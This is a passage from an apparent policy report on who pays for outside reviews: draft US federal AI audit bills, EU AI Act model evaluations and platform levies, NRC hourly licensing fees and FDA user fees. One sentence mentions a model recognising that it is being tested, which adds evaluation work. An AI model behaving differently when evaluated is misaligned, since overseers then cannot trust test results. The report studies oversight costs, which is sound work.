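A draft federal bill would go further by requiring government licenses for the organizations that audit the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft for comment on 4 June 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit them at least twice a year, and again whenever the director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

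CAISI would issue the licenses. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says the draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and lets it charge fees to verifiers and large developers. Developers would presumably also pay the verifiers' fees indirectly, through higher audit prices. A non-profit that refuses money from developers, as METR does, would need donors to cover its fee.

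Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It was drawn from the June draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets up two kinds of examination, depending on the developer's size.

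A large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The bill counts a developer as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The payment rules, including the ban on tying payment to results, are almost word for word the same as those in Illinois. The auditor would have broader access than in Illinois, covering staff and systems as well as documents, and the access must be timely. The penalty is also much heavier. A developer without an audit could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, so skipping the audit would soon cost more than any plausible fee.

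A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would have a harder job than the auditor, because it would have to judge continuously whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks.

Nobody could reliably set a fixed price for that work in advance. The verifier would have to report at least every six months but could report more often if it thought the risks called for it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would be in charge and could order an extra assessment at any time. The verifier would have seven days to file a supplemental report after deciding that an earlier finding no longer held, and seven days to give its opinion on any corrections the developer proposed. Those deadlines apply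 only to its responses, and the assessment itself could take as long as the verifier needed within the six-month cycle.

The bill doesn't specify how a developer should pay a verifier. The section on annual audits bans payment tied to results, but the section on verifiers has no equivalent ban. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and require verifiers to report their sources of funding, and those rules could also cover how verifiers are paid. A verifier charging by the hour could earn more by deciding that the risks called for more frequent reports. A verifier charging a fixed annual fee would have a reason to report only twice a year, and each extra assessment the government ordered would reduce its profit. Charging a fixed price for the two regular reports and a daily rate for anything extra would reduce both problems.

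A verifier's license would depend on its independence from the AI industry, although the companies it assesses would be among its main customers. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on the verifiers' independence, number and capacity. The reports wouldn't have to cover prices, so Congress could learn that there are too few verifiers without learning what they charge. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for willful misconduct. That should lower their insurance costs and so their prices, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. The Illinois Act doesn't give auditors this protection.

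The Under Secretary would charge large developers a fee to cover only the cost of registration, which mainly means keeping a list of developers and their disclosure statements. Licensing the verifiers and reading their reports would need other funding. Illinois and New York, by contrast, charge developers for the cost of administering their entire laws.

The federal bill could also have blocked the Illinois audits before they began. The *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the July version would bar states from imposing new obligations on third-party auditing, and names the Illinois and New York laws as targets. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Congress has passed neither version. Illinois law already provides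 that if the state agency designates a federal law with audit requirements at least as strict as the state's, a developer can comply with that law instead and avoid paying for two audits of the same practices.

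## Who pays for model evaluations in the European Union

In the European Union, an outside evaluation of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task and that companies build into many products, can happen in two ways. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice hires and pays outside evaluators. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also evaluate the model under Article 92 of the AI Act, but no rule lets it bill the developer. Large online platforms, by contrast, pay for their own auditors and also share the Commission's supervision costs through a levy, which several of them are challenging in court.

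### Evaluators hired under the code of practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk". The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, but only the code requires them to use outside evaluators.

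Signatories to the code have to appoint qualified independent evaluators in addition to running their own tests. They are exempt if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already shown to be safe. They are also exempt if they looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

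The code also gives at least 20 business days as an adequate period for most risks and testing methods. That is longer than the two to three weeks that OpenAI listed as its longest continuous access, but shorter than the 30 days that the shortest job took in the invented example at the start. Under the code, evaluators should also get enough computing power for long and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that would make a model look weaker than it is.

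The code doesn't set a price or a form of charge, so the contract determines who pays for an overrun. The wording slightly favors the evaluator, because a developer that insisted on a low fixed fee might struggle to show that the resources were adequate. But the exception for developers that find nobody qualified favors the developer. Specialists are scarce, and a developer that offers poor terms is more likely to fail to find an evaluator and qualify for the exception.

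### What the Commission can demand under Article 92

The European Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out when the Commission may evaluate a model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models, may do so if the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult a board of member state representatives. Before asking for access, it can discuss the developer's own tests and safeguards with the company, which may make an evaluation unnecessary.

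Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, allows the European Commission to demand much more access than evaluators usually get under a voluntary agreement. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and any access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so the developer can't watch the tests and prepare its defense.

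The Commission's decision must set a time limit for providing access. It may also set minimum speeds for the model's responses, so the Commission could avoid the tight token limit that the outside investigators at OpenAI had on their first visit. A developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons, and the Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

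### No bill and no deadline

The 2026 regulation does not charge the developer a fee or give the Commission a right to recover its costs. It also sets no maximum length for an evaluation. Its time limits mostly concern the developer, which must provide access by a set date and gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The nearest thing to a deadline for the Commission is a limitation period of five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for access restarts that period, up to ten years in total, plus any time the case spends in court.

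The Commission therefore pays for its own overruns. In 2025, an official cost it an average of €237,657 a year and a contract employee €126,839, including buildings and IT, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which covers its work on online platforms. At those rates, two officials and two contract employees working on an evaluation for three months would cost about €182,000, and each extra month would add about €61,000. Outside experts would cost extra.

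The developer still has considerable costs, since it has to set up the access, provide staff to answer questions and probably pay lawyers to deal with the Commission. The regulation has no provision for paying for model use, so the developer presumably covers that too. The investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 in credits, and a Commission team that doesn't pay for tokens and has no fixed end date could use far more. METR's work for developers divides the costs in a similar way, but the Commission, unlike METR, doesn't need the developer's goodwill to get access.

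An evaluation under Article 92 doesn't in itself delay a release, since developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model. The Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage. Without such an order, a developer loses little from a slow evaluation, while the public faces more risk because people may be using a dangerous model during the tests.

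### Choosing and paying the experts

The Commission can evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can choose the experts through an open call, from a standing list, through ordinary public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel, which has 60 members according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

When it checks an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts over at least the previous 12 months with any developer, not just the one under evaluation. These contracts don't automatically exclude an expert, but Apollo's four-month contract with OpenAI could count against it for at least a year after the contract ends. METR accepts no fees, but it signs agreements with developers to get access. The Commission therefore has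 most reason to question the independence of the organizations with the most experience of testing unreleased models. Because there are only a few hundred specialists, a strict reading of the rule could leave it short of experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs pay for the panel's ordinary work. The Commission may appoint a lead expert, called a rapporteur, and two contributors for each task. It pays them if the AI Office requested the task. The Commission's general rules determine the rates, which do not appear in the regulation. The Commission also reimburses travel, as far as its budget allows.

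Panel members who decide on their own to prepare an alert about a dangerous model have no right to pay under these rules. An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel (31 members if all 60 seats are filled), so writing one and persuading the others can take a good deal of unpaid work. This seems a poor place to save money, since an alert is one of the main reasons for the Commission to open an evaluation.

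Under the regulation, an appointment to an Article 92 evaluation is separate from the panel's tasks, so the pay for it presumably depends on the terms of the appointment. National authorities can also use the panel's experts, and may have to pay the same rate as the Commission under Article 69 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026.

The Commission also buys evaluation work from contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots. Five lots each covered one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and broader harms to society. For each, contractors were to model how the harm could occur, build tests and monitor the risk. The remaining lot was for software to test AI agents. At the $10,000 per person-week used above to check audit prices,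 and treating a euro as a dollar, €9 million pays for about 900 person-weeks, or roughly 20 person-years. Spread across all the subjects and developers, that is enough to build a set of tests, but probably not to also run long investigations of several companies.

### When the developer pays for a product check

The AI Act's cost rules are stricter when the Commission examines a finished product. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a law that amended the Act in July 2026. The law put the AI Office in charge of most AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a product breaks the rules, the office may reclaim from the company all its supervision and enforcement costs for that breach, including staff and technical resources. For high-risk products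 that need an outside assessment before sale, the maker pays the assessor directly.

If the AI Office examines a chatbot and finds a breach, the company may have to reimburse the full cost, including any overrun. If the office examines the model inside the chatbot under Article 92 and finds the same fault, it can fine the company but has no equivalent right to reimbursement. If either examination finds nothing wrong, the Commission pays.

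The charge for a product check thus depends on the result, which the Illinois law forbids for payments to private auditors. The risk of a biased result is smaller with a public body, because its staff don't earn more by finding a fault. But an office short of money would have some reason to examine products rather than models, even when the models pose the more serious danger.

### The levy on large platforms

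Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, the largest services must pay private auditors for independent audits and also pay a yearly supervisory fee (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The law's strictest rules, including these, apply to services that at least 45 million people in the EU, about 10% of the population, use each month. Each service must be audited at least once a year, and it chooses the auditor and negotiates the price. The second round of audits, in 2024 and 2025, covered 23 services, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

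*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how the European Commission calculates its supervisory fee. Each year the Commission estimates the following year's supervision costs, including staff, software, studies and consultants. The estimate can include consultants who examine a platform's audit, so the fee can help pay for checking the auditors that platforms hired.

The Commission then divides the total among the services. A service with 45 to 54.9 million monthly users has a coefficient of 1, and each further 10 million users adds 0.2. The Commission multiplies the coefficient by the fraction of the year the service was subject to the rules. Each service's share of the total is its result divided by the sum of all the services' results.

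No company pays more than 0.05% of its corporate group's worldwide profit in the previous year. When the cap reduces a company's fee, the Commission charges the difference to the companies still below their caps, and repeats this until it has allocated the full amount. The table gives an invented example in which the costs are €30 million and four companies each have one service for the whole year.

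| Company | Monthly users | Coefficient | Share before the cap | Profit last year | Cap | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 2.0 | €10 million | €60 billion | €30 million | €16 million |
| B | 80 million | 1.6 | €8 million | €20 billion | €10 million | €10 million |
| C | 70 million | 1.4 | €7 million | Loss | €0 | €0 |
| D | 50 million | 1.0 | €5 million | €8 billion | €4 million | €4 million |
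| Total | | 6.0 | €30 million | | | €30 million |

C pays nothing because it made a loss, and D's cap saves it €1 million. That leaves €8 million for A and B to cover. B reaches its own cap after taking €2 million, so A takes the other €6 million and pays 60% more than its original share.

After the 2025 court ruling, Meta complained that companies making a loss avoid the fee even if they have vast numbers of users, PYMNTS reported. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). The cap allows a fee that high only if the company's profit is at least €22 billion.

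A levy on AI developers with the same cap could collect nothing from a developer that has hundreds of millions of users but loses money. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and the obligations start four months after OpenAI receives notice. If they began on 15 December, OpenAI would owe the existing fee for 17 days of 2026, under 5% of the full-year amount. In any year after a loss it would owe nothing, and the other companies would pay its share. It will have to buy the yearly audit whether or not it makes a profit.

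### How well the Commission estimated its costs

The Commission collects the levy before it spends the money, so the companies bear the risk of a poor estimate, at least at first. The Commission reports that it forecast costs of €58.2 million for 2025 and spent €42.6 million. It hired 80 people that year, but later than planned, so staff cost €8.1 million less than forecast. Other spending was €7.6 million below forecast.

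The surplus of about €15.7 million was 27% of the forecast. The Commission has to deduct it from the estimate for 2027, which determines the fees at the end of 2026. The companies paid the money at the end of 2024, so they will have waited two years for the credit. A company that joined in the meantime will benefit from a surplus it didn't contribute to. The Commission adds a deficit to a later estimate in the same way. The EU's rule is fairer to the companies than the Illinois law, which provides only for deficits.

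Enforcing the Digital Services Act cost the Commission €46.1 million in 2025. It paid about €3.6 million of that from the EU's general budget, because the law limits the fee it charges companies to certain tasks. At the end of 2025 it collected €54.8 million for its work in 2026, an average of about €2.3 million for each of the 24 services then designated. All the companies paid on time.

The levy has given the Commission a predictable source of money for hiring specialists, but the AI Office has no similar funding for its model evaluations. The July 2026 amendments require the EU to give the office adequate resources but leave the amount to the annual budget, so the office has to fund long evaluations from the same money as its other work.

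### Why the court annulled the fee decisions

Meta and TikTok sued over their first fees, for 2023, objecting to how the Commission had counted their users. The Commission had found that companies used different methods to count users and that some wouldn't disclose theirs, so it made its own estimates for every service with data from two analytics companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. It attached the method to each company's fee decision.

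Because the total is fixed, each company's user count affects the other companies' shares. If the Commission counted 100 million users for B in the example instead of 80 million, B's share before the cap would rise from €8 million to about €9.4 million, and A's would fall from €10 million to the same amount.

On 10 September 2025, the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled the fee decisions for both companies. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), however, it rejected TikTok's argument that the Commission had to use the numbers companies reported. The court accepted that the Commission could use one method for everyone, because it had good reason to doubt that the companies' own figures were comparable and because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others.

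The Commission lost because it had put its method for counting users in the wrong legal document. The Digital Services Act requires it to set out the detailed method for the fee in a delegated act, a type of general rule. Before adopting one, the Commission has to consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament and the Council can object before it takes effect. The 2023 regulation is a delegated act, but it contains only the coefficients and doesn't explain how to count users. The judges considered the count an essential part of the fee, so the Commission had to put the counting method in a delegated act and could not just attach it to decisions addressed to individual companies.

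The companies didn't get their money back. The court found no error in the obligation to pay, and it kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final so that the Commission could correct the method (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission could do so by amending its 2023 regulation or adopting a new one (de la Vega, *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*, 2025).

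A law that creates a levy should define the measure it is based on and how to obtain it, including which data to use when companies' figures don't match. The coefficients were precise to one decimal place, but the dispute was over the number they were applied to. Revenue would be easier to use for AI developers because it comes from audited accounts, though the rule would still have to specify whether to count the whole corporate group or only its AI business. The ruling rests on EU law and has no force in the United States, but Illinois and New York have specified less than the Commission did, since both require "pro rata" shares without defining them.

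### Fees since the ruling

The Commission appealed the Meta judgment on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and has also appealed the TikTok judgment. It continued to charge supervisory fees, issuing a new fee decision for TikTok on 26 November 2025 that TikTok challenged in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TikTok filed lawsuit seeking annulment of decision imposing supervisory fees*.

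By the end of March 2026, eleven cases about the fees were pending. Two concerned the decisions for 2023, three the decisions for 2024 and six the decisions for 2025. Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had joined Meta and TikTok in suing. All the companies still paid their 2025 fees by the deadline.

The 12-month period for correcting the method hasn't started because of the Commission's appeals. In August 2026, Brandstätter reported in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that the counting method was still unclear and would probably remain so until the court ruled. The uncertainty also affects smaller services near the threshold of 45 million users, because the count can determine whether they have to pay for yearly audits and the levy.

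## Nuclear licensing in the United States: hourly charges

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, bills companies for most of what it does, whereas the European Commission has no right to bill an AI developer for evaluating its model. A company that wants approval for a new reactor design pays for the NRC's review by the hour, and until October 2026 the bill had no fixed limit.

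### Two kinds of charge

The NRC must recover its budget through fees, except for some activities that taxpayers fund, such as international work. According to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), it had to collect about $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget in the year to September 2026.

Service fees recover the cost of work for one company, such as reviewing its application or inspecting its plant. The NRC multiplies the hours its staff spend by an hourly rate and adds what it pays contractors. It charges a flat fee for small, routine licenses, based on the average hours such licenses have taken. It expected service fees to bring in $188.2 million. Annual fees cover the other $630.6 million, which pays for work that benefits many companies, such as doing research and writing rules. Each of the 95 operating power reactors owed $5.88 million for 2026.

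The NRC calculates annual fees by subtracting the service fees it expects to bill from the total it has to recover. For 2026 it expected to bill the power reactor group $15.5 million less in service fees than the year before, partly because it had become quicker at renewing licenses. The drop in service fees added about $163,000 to each reactor's annual fee.

Congress sets the NRC's budget, so billing more hours doesn't increase it. If the agency bills applicants more, license holders owe less. Unlike a private evaluator paid by the hour, the NRC mostly can't profit from delay, but it also loses little by being slow.

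### How the NRC calculates the hourly rate

The NRC's full rate is $337 an hour. To set it, the agency adds up the pay of the staff who do the reviews and inspections, the cost of supporting their programs, and its general overhead, then divides the total by the hours those staff can work. It counts 1,481 hours a year for each of them, after subtracting leave, training and administrative tasks.

| | Full rate | Reduced rate |
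|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits of direct staff | $361.3 million | $282.8 million (reactor safety staff only) |
| Program support | $115.3 million | Not charged |
| Agency overhead | $312.3 million | Not charged |
| Total | $788.9 million | $282.8 million |
| Direct staff hours | 2,343,090 | 1,831,405 |
| Rate per hour | $337 | $154 |

More than half of the full rate pays for people and services other than the reviewer. The rate rose from $318 the year before, although the costs it covers fell by $26.9 million. The NRC expected to have about 121 fewer direct staff, mainly because of resignations, while its overhead hardly changed, so it had to spread that overhead over fewer hours. A review that takes the same number of hours now costs the applicant 6% more.

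Since October 2025, companies seeking approval for advanced reactors have paid the reduced rate, which comes from the ADVANCE Act of 2024. They pay only for the reviewers' own time, and general taxation covers the overhead, which comes to $19.4 million in 2026. Companies still preparing an application also get the reduced rate, but only until September 2030.

### The NuScale review

NuScale Power designs small modular reactors, which are much smaller than ordinary power reactors and can be installed in groups. It submitted its first design at the end of 2016. The NRC accepted the application on 23 March 2017, according to its *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*, and set a 42-month review schedule.

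The staff finished their safety evaluation on 28 August 2020, just over 41 months after accepting the application. The NRC then had to turn the approval into a regulation, which it did in January 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The rule took effect in late February, more than six years after NuScale applied.

The first phase of the review took 115,000 hours, according to NuScale. At $300 an hour, slightly more than the NRC charged in 2021, that phase would have cost $34.5 million. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives an average of 179,395 staff hours for six completed design certifications. A review that took that many hours would have cost about $54 million at the same rate.

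NuScale says it spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of staff time developing the information for its application, so the NRC's fees were probably around a tenth of NuScale's own costs. The NRC made a similar point in *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015), after some people mistook an $800 million estimate for another reactor project for the price of a license. Most of that sum was for developing and testing the design.

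The NRC met its deadline for the safety evaluation but exceeded its internal estimates of the hours. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) acknowledges that it did not give NuScale an estimate of the hours at the start. It also had no system for comparing the hours spent with the share of the work completed, so it noticed the overrun late. Because the date was fixed and the NRC charged by the hour, the extra work increased the bill.

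Much of the extra work came from the unfinished design. NuScale had not completed the required piping design when it applied. Tests of a new valve in the emergency cooling system during the review led to many design changes, which NRC staff then had to assess. The NRC also wanted answers to its questions within 30 days, but NuScale asked for 60 and met that limit about 70% of the time.

The staff spent some of the hours on serious safety questions, including whether the steam generators could become unstable. Another was whether the chain reaction could restart after the emergency cooling system came on, because boron, which absorbs neutrons, might move to the wrong part of the reactor. NuScale made some of its changes to complete the design and others in response to the staff's concerns. A reviewer charging a fixed fee would have had to cover the cost of this work or leave the questions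 open.

The NRC controlled the hours better in the last phases of the review. It made detailed estimates for them, checked spending against the estimates every two weeks, and closed the billing code for each part of the review when that part was complete, so that nobody could charge more time to it by mistake. It finished those phases within the estimates despite late design changes. But by then the staff knew the design well and had identified most of the problems.

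### Making the bill predictable

The NRC has published estimates for common kinds of work since 2017, based on the hours that past jobs took. The shortest of the six design certifications took 108,000 hours and the longest 257,104, a difference of about $50 million at the current full rate. Amendments to a reactor license took between 30 and 1,819 hours, with an average of 263. These figures exclude pre-application meetings, and those for design certifications also exclude contractors' work.

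The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2020) examined the NRC's billing and found that the estimates were less useful than they looked. The NRC had updated only two of the six sets as promised by December 2019. Most didn't specify whether they included project management, which can account for about two thirds of the hours billed for some kinds of work.

GAO also interviewed 11 license holders, too few to represent the whole industry. Several said that project managers didn't always tell them how work was progressing, so bills could be higher than they expected. Some jobs run for years and the NRC bills every quarter, so a company can pay several invoices without knowing how much work remains.

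One NRC office warned companies when it expected a job to exceed the estimated hours by more than 25%. A review estimated at 100,000 hours could therefore run over by 25,000 hours, or $8.4 million at the current rate, without a warning. The office responsible for new reactors, which handled most of the NuScale review, had no policy on such warnings. It tracked the percentage completed but didn't share it with applicants.

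Applicants can reduce the uncertainty by talking to the NRC before they apply. The introductory meetings are free, but the NRC has to start charging once the discussion becomes technical. NuScale used these talks to settle some issues early, but the design it described at the first meetings didn't include the valve that later caused so much trouble.

A 2019 act required the NRC to set milestones for each kind of review and report certain delays. In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which called for fixed deadlines of 12 or 18 months, enforced by limits on fees. When the NRC published its 2026 fees, it had not yet written those deadlines into its rules but was already using them to plan reviews. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC has since adopted faster schedules for hearings in which opponents challenge an application.

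The NRC says it has recently completed reviews of new reactors early and with fewer resources than it estimated. It approved NuScale's second design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule. That design was larger than the first but came from the same company, so the staff presumably had less to learn. These results don't show how well the NRC can estimate the cost of reviewing an unfamiliar design. In 2023 GAO recommended that the NRC develop procedures for scheduling reviews of incomplete applications, including those for first-of-a-kind designs.

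### The cap on fees

Since 1 October 2026, the NRC has capped what an applicant pays for a review. The cap for certifying a design with no earlier approvals is $33.6 million, or $17.0 million for an advanced reactor. The NRC can set a lower cap for an application after accepting it, and applications it accepted before October also get individual caps.

The NRC calculates each of the two published caps by multiplying the hours it expects to need by the hourly rate and adding the cost of contractors. The caps differ by $16.6 million and the rates by $183, which implies about 90,700 hours. Contractors account for the remaining $3 million.

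| Design certification | Staff hours | Cost at $337 an hour | Cost at $154 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours implied by the new cap | 90,700 | $30.6 million | $14.0 million |
| Shortest of six past reviews | 108,000 | $36.4 million | $16.6 million |
| Average of the six | 179,395 | $60.5 million | $27.6 million |
| Longest of the six | 257,104 | $86.6 million | $39.6 million |

The cap therefore assumes that reviewing a new design will take about half the average time of past reviews, and less time than the shortest of them. The first phase of the NuScale review alone would have exceeded the cap. The NRC says it used past data but removed outliers, such as reviews in which the applicant wasn't diligent, and allowed for savings it expects from recent reforms.

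The NRC has promised that if a review exceeds the cap, it will finish the work without charging the extra cost to the applicant or other license holders, so taxpayers would pay it. A review of average length would exceed the cap by about 88,700 hours, which would cost taxpayers $29.9 million at the full rate.

The NRC can raise a cap only for what it calls "applicant failure", which is something that a diligent applicant could reasonably have controlled, that the NRC did not cause, and that substantially delays the review or significantly increases the work. An applicant's request to pause the review would qualify, but unexpected difficulty in assessing the design would not.

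The cap covers the period from acceptance of a complete application to the final decision. Technical meetings before then are still charged by the hour with no fixed limit, so more of the work and the bill could move to that earlier stage.

### Whether hourly charges deter newcomers

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a non-profit that supports nuclear power, argues that charging applicants the full cost slows innovation. It notes that the Federal Aviation Administration charges nothing for licensing, while the Food and Drug Administration combines public money with company fees. According to the Alliance's *Unlocking Nuclear Innovation through NRC Fee Reform* (2023), the first company with a new kind of reactor also pays for the NRC to write procedures and train staff, which later applicants benefit from.

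Alex Gilbert of the Alliance argued in POWER's *Are NRC Fees Limiting Innovation in the Nuclear Industry?* that large companies could absorb these fees more easily than the small ones now entering the industry. Gilbert's colleagues also worry that the NRC can't hire and train staff before new applications arrive if it depends on applicants' fees.

NuScale's spending suggests that fees are not the main obstacle, since a company that can't raise $50 million for the review is unlikely to raise $500 million for the design. Uncertainty about the size of the bill may matter more. Judging by past reviews, a company applying for a design certification at the full rate without a cap would have to prepare for a bill of $36 million to $87 million, and an investor may want the higher sum in reserve before the review begins.

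The usual reply is that limiting the applicant's bill doesn't limit the work, so either someone else pays for the extra hours or the regulator stops early. Taxpayers have a reason to contribute because they benefit from safe reactors, as the Alliance itself argues. But other companies shouldn't have to pay for a competitor's unfinished design, and the NRC's exception for applicant failure may not be strict enough to keep the public from paying for it.

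Some commenters on the NRC's proposal feared that staff would avoid work that might exceed a cap, and that applicants would have a reason to respond slowly. The NRC disagreed. It expects the caps to make its staff identify important safety issues earlier, and it expects applicants to cooperate because a serious delay could raise their cap. No major design review that began under the caps can have finished yet, so these predictions are untested.

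The NRC also has fewer experienced people to meet the new targets. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior staff and that "you can only ask them to do so much", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. If a review needs twice the hours that the cap assumes, the staff can either ask for more time and public money or examine the design less thoroughly, which would be harder for outsiders to see.

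### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI evaluators could, like the NRC, set a cap only after seeing what they have to review. The agency agreed with a commenter that the scope and length of a review are not well understood until the application arrives. An evaluator could charge by the day for a short first look at the model, the access provided and the developer's own test results, and then quote a cap for the rest. In the invented example at the start, the evaluator knows after 40 days whether the job will take 90. An initial look that revealed this within a week would be far more useful than a careful estimate made before the model arrived.

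The definition of applicant failure would also work in an evaluation contract. If a developer replaces the checkpoint halfway through testing or delivers records late, it should pay for the repeated work, because it controls both. If the model recognizes that it is being tested, neither side is at fault, and the extra work should count toward the cap.

The NRC also charges much less when it has already approved part of a design. The cap for such a design is $16.8 million, about half the cap for an entirely new one. The NRC can charge less because the approved part stays the same, whereas an AI evaluator has to repeat most of its tests for each new model. But reactor designs can also change, and much of NuScale's overrun came from the parts of its design that were still changing.

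NRC reviewers also have detailed regulations to check a design against, while Illinois will ask auditors to follow standards for frontier AI that are still at an early stage. This contrast has weakened because the NRC is rewriting its rules. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, described in POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. It has also adopted a new licensing route, known as Part 53, but says it doesn't yet have the data to set separate caps for it. Anyone setting a standard price for AI audits would also lack data from similar past reviews.

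The number of companies sharing the fixed costs also differs. The NRC can keep a large permanent staff partly because 95 reactors pay an annual fee whether or not they need a review. If an AI regulator had $30 million a year in fixed costs and six large developers to charge, each would owe $5 million a year before any testing. That is close to what a reactor pays, and the largest developers could afford it, but the bill would rise to $6 million each if one of the six left.

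NuScale also had a strong reason to keep paying, because US customers couldn't build its reactor without the NRC's approval. An American AI developer can usually release a model before an evaluation is finished. If the hourly bill grows, it can end the contract and launch anyway, so an AI evaluation with open-ended charges is much less likely to be completed than a reactor review charged the same way.

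## Drug and device review in the United States: fixed fees and deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new medicines and many medical devices can go on sale. It charges the same fee for every application of a given type, however long the review takes, whereas the nuclear regulator bills by the hour. The FDA also aims to finish most reviews by a set date.

Congress introduced drug fees in 1992 and device fees in 2002. According to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, drug companies supported the drug fees on condition that they were reasonable, that the money went only to improving reviews, and that the FDA committed to review targets. The FDA and the drug and device companies renegotiate the fees and targets every five years, and Congress then has to pass a law to put the deal into effect (Holland & Knight, *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization*,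 2026). The current agreements expire in September 2027.

### What companies pay

The table gives the main fees for the year to September 2027, from the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* and *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

| What the fee is for | Standard fee | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| New drug, application with clinical data | $4,600,753 | Waiver possible for a first application |
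| New drug, application without clinical data | $2,300,376 | Waiver possible for a first application |
| Each approved drug product, per year | $416,857 | Waiver possible in some cases |
| High-risk device (premarket approval) | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| New type of device with lower risk (De Novo) | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Device similar to one already on sale (510(k)) | $28,653 | $7,163 |

Device companies also pay $13,785 a year to register each establishment. A company qualifies as a small business if it and its affiliates have gross receipts below $100 million, and it may pay nothing for its first premarket application if those receipts are below $30 million, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces FY2027 MDUFA Fees* (2026). Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the drug application fee.

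The FDA sets every device fee as a percentage of the premarket approval fee. A De Novo request costs 30% of that fee and a 510(k) costs 4.5%, so the fees roughly follow the amount of work each route usually takes. Within a route, the fee is the same however difficult the review is.

### How the FDA calculates a fee

The FDA sets drug fees by dividing a revenue target by the number of fees it expects to collect. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows the steps for the year ending September 2026.

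| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Base revenue set by law | $1,434.38 million |
| Inflation | $72.17 million |
| Hiring, retention and extra posts | $8.86 million |
| Other direct costs | $40.63 million |
| Revenue target | $1,556.04 million |
| 20% of the target, from application fees | $311.21 million |
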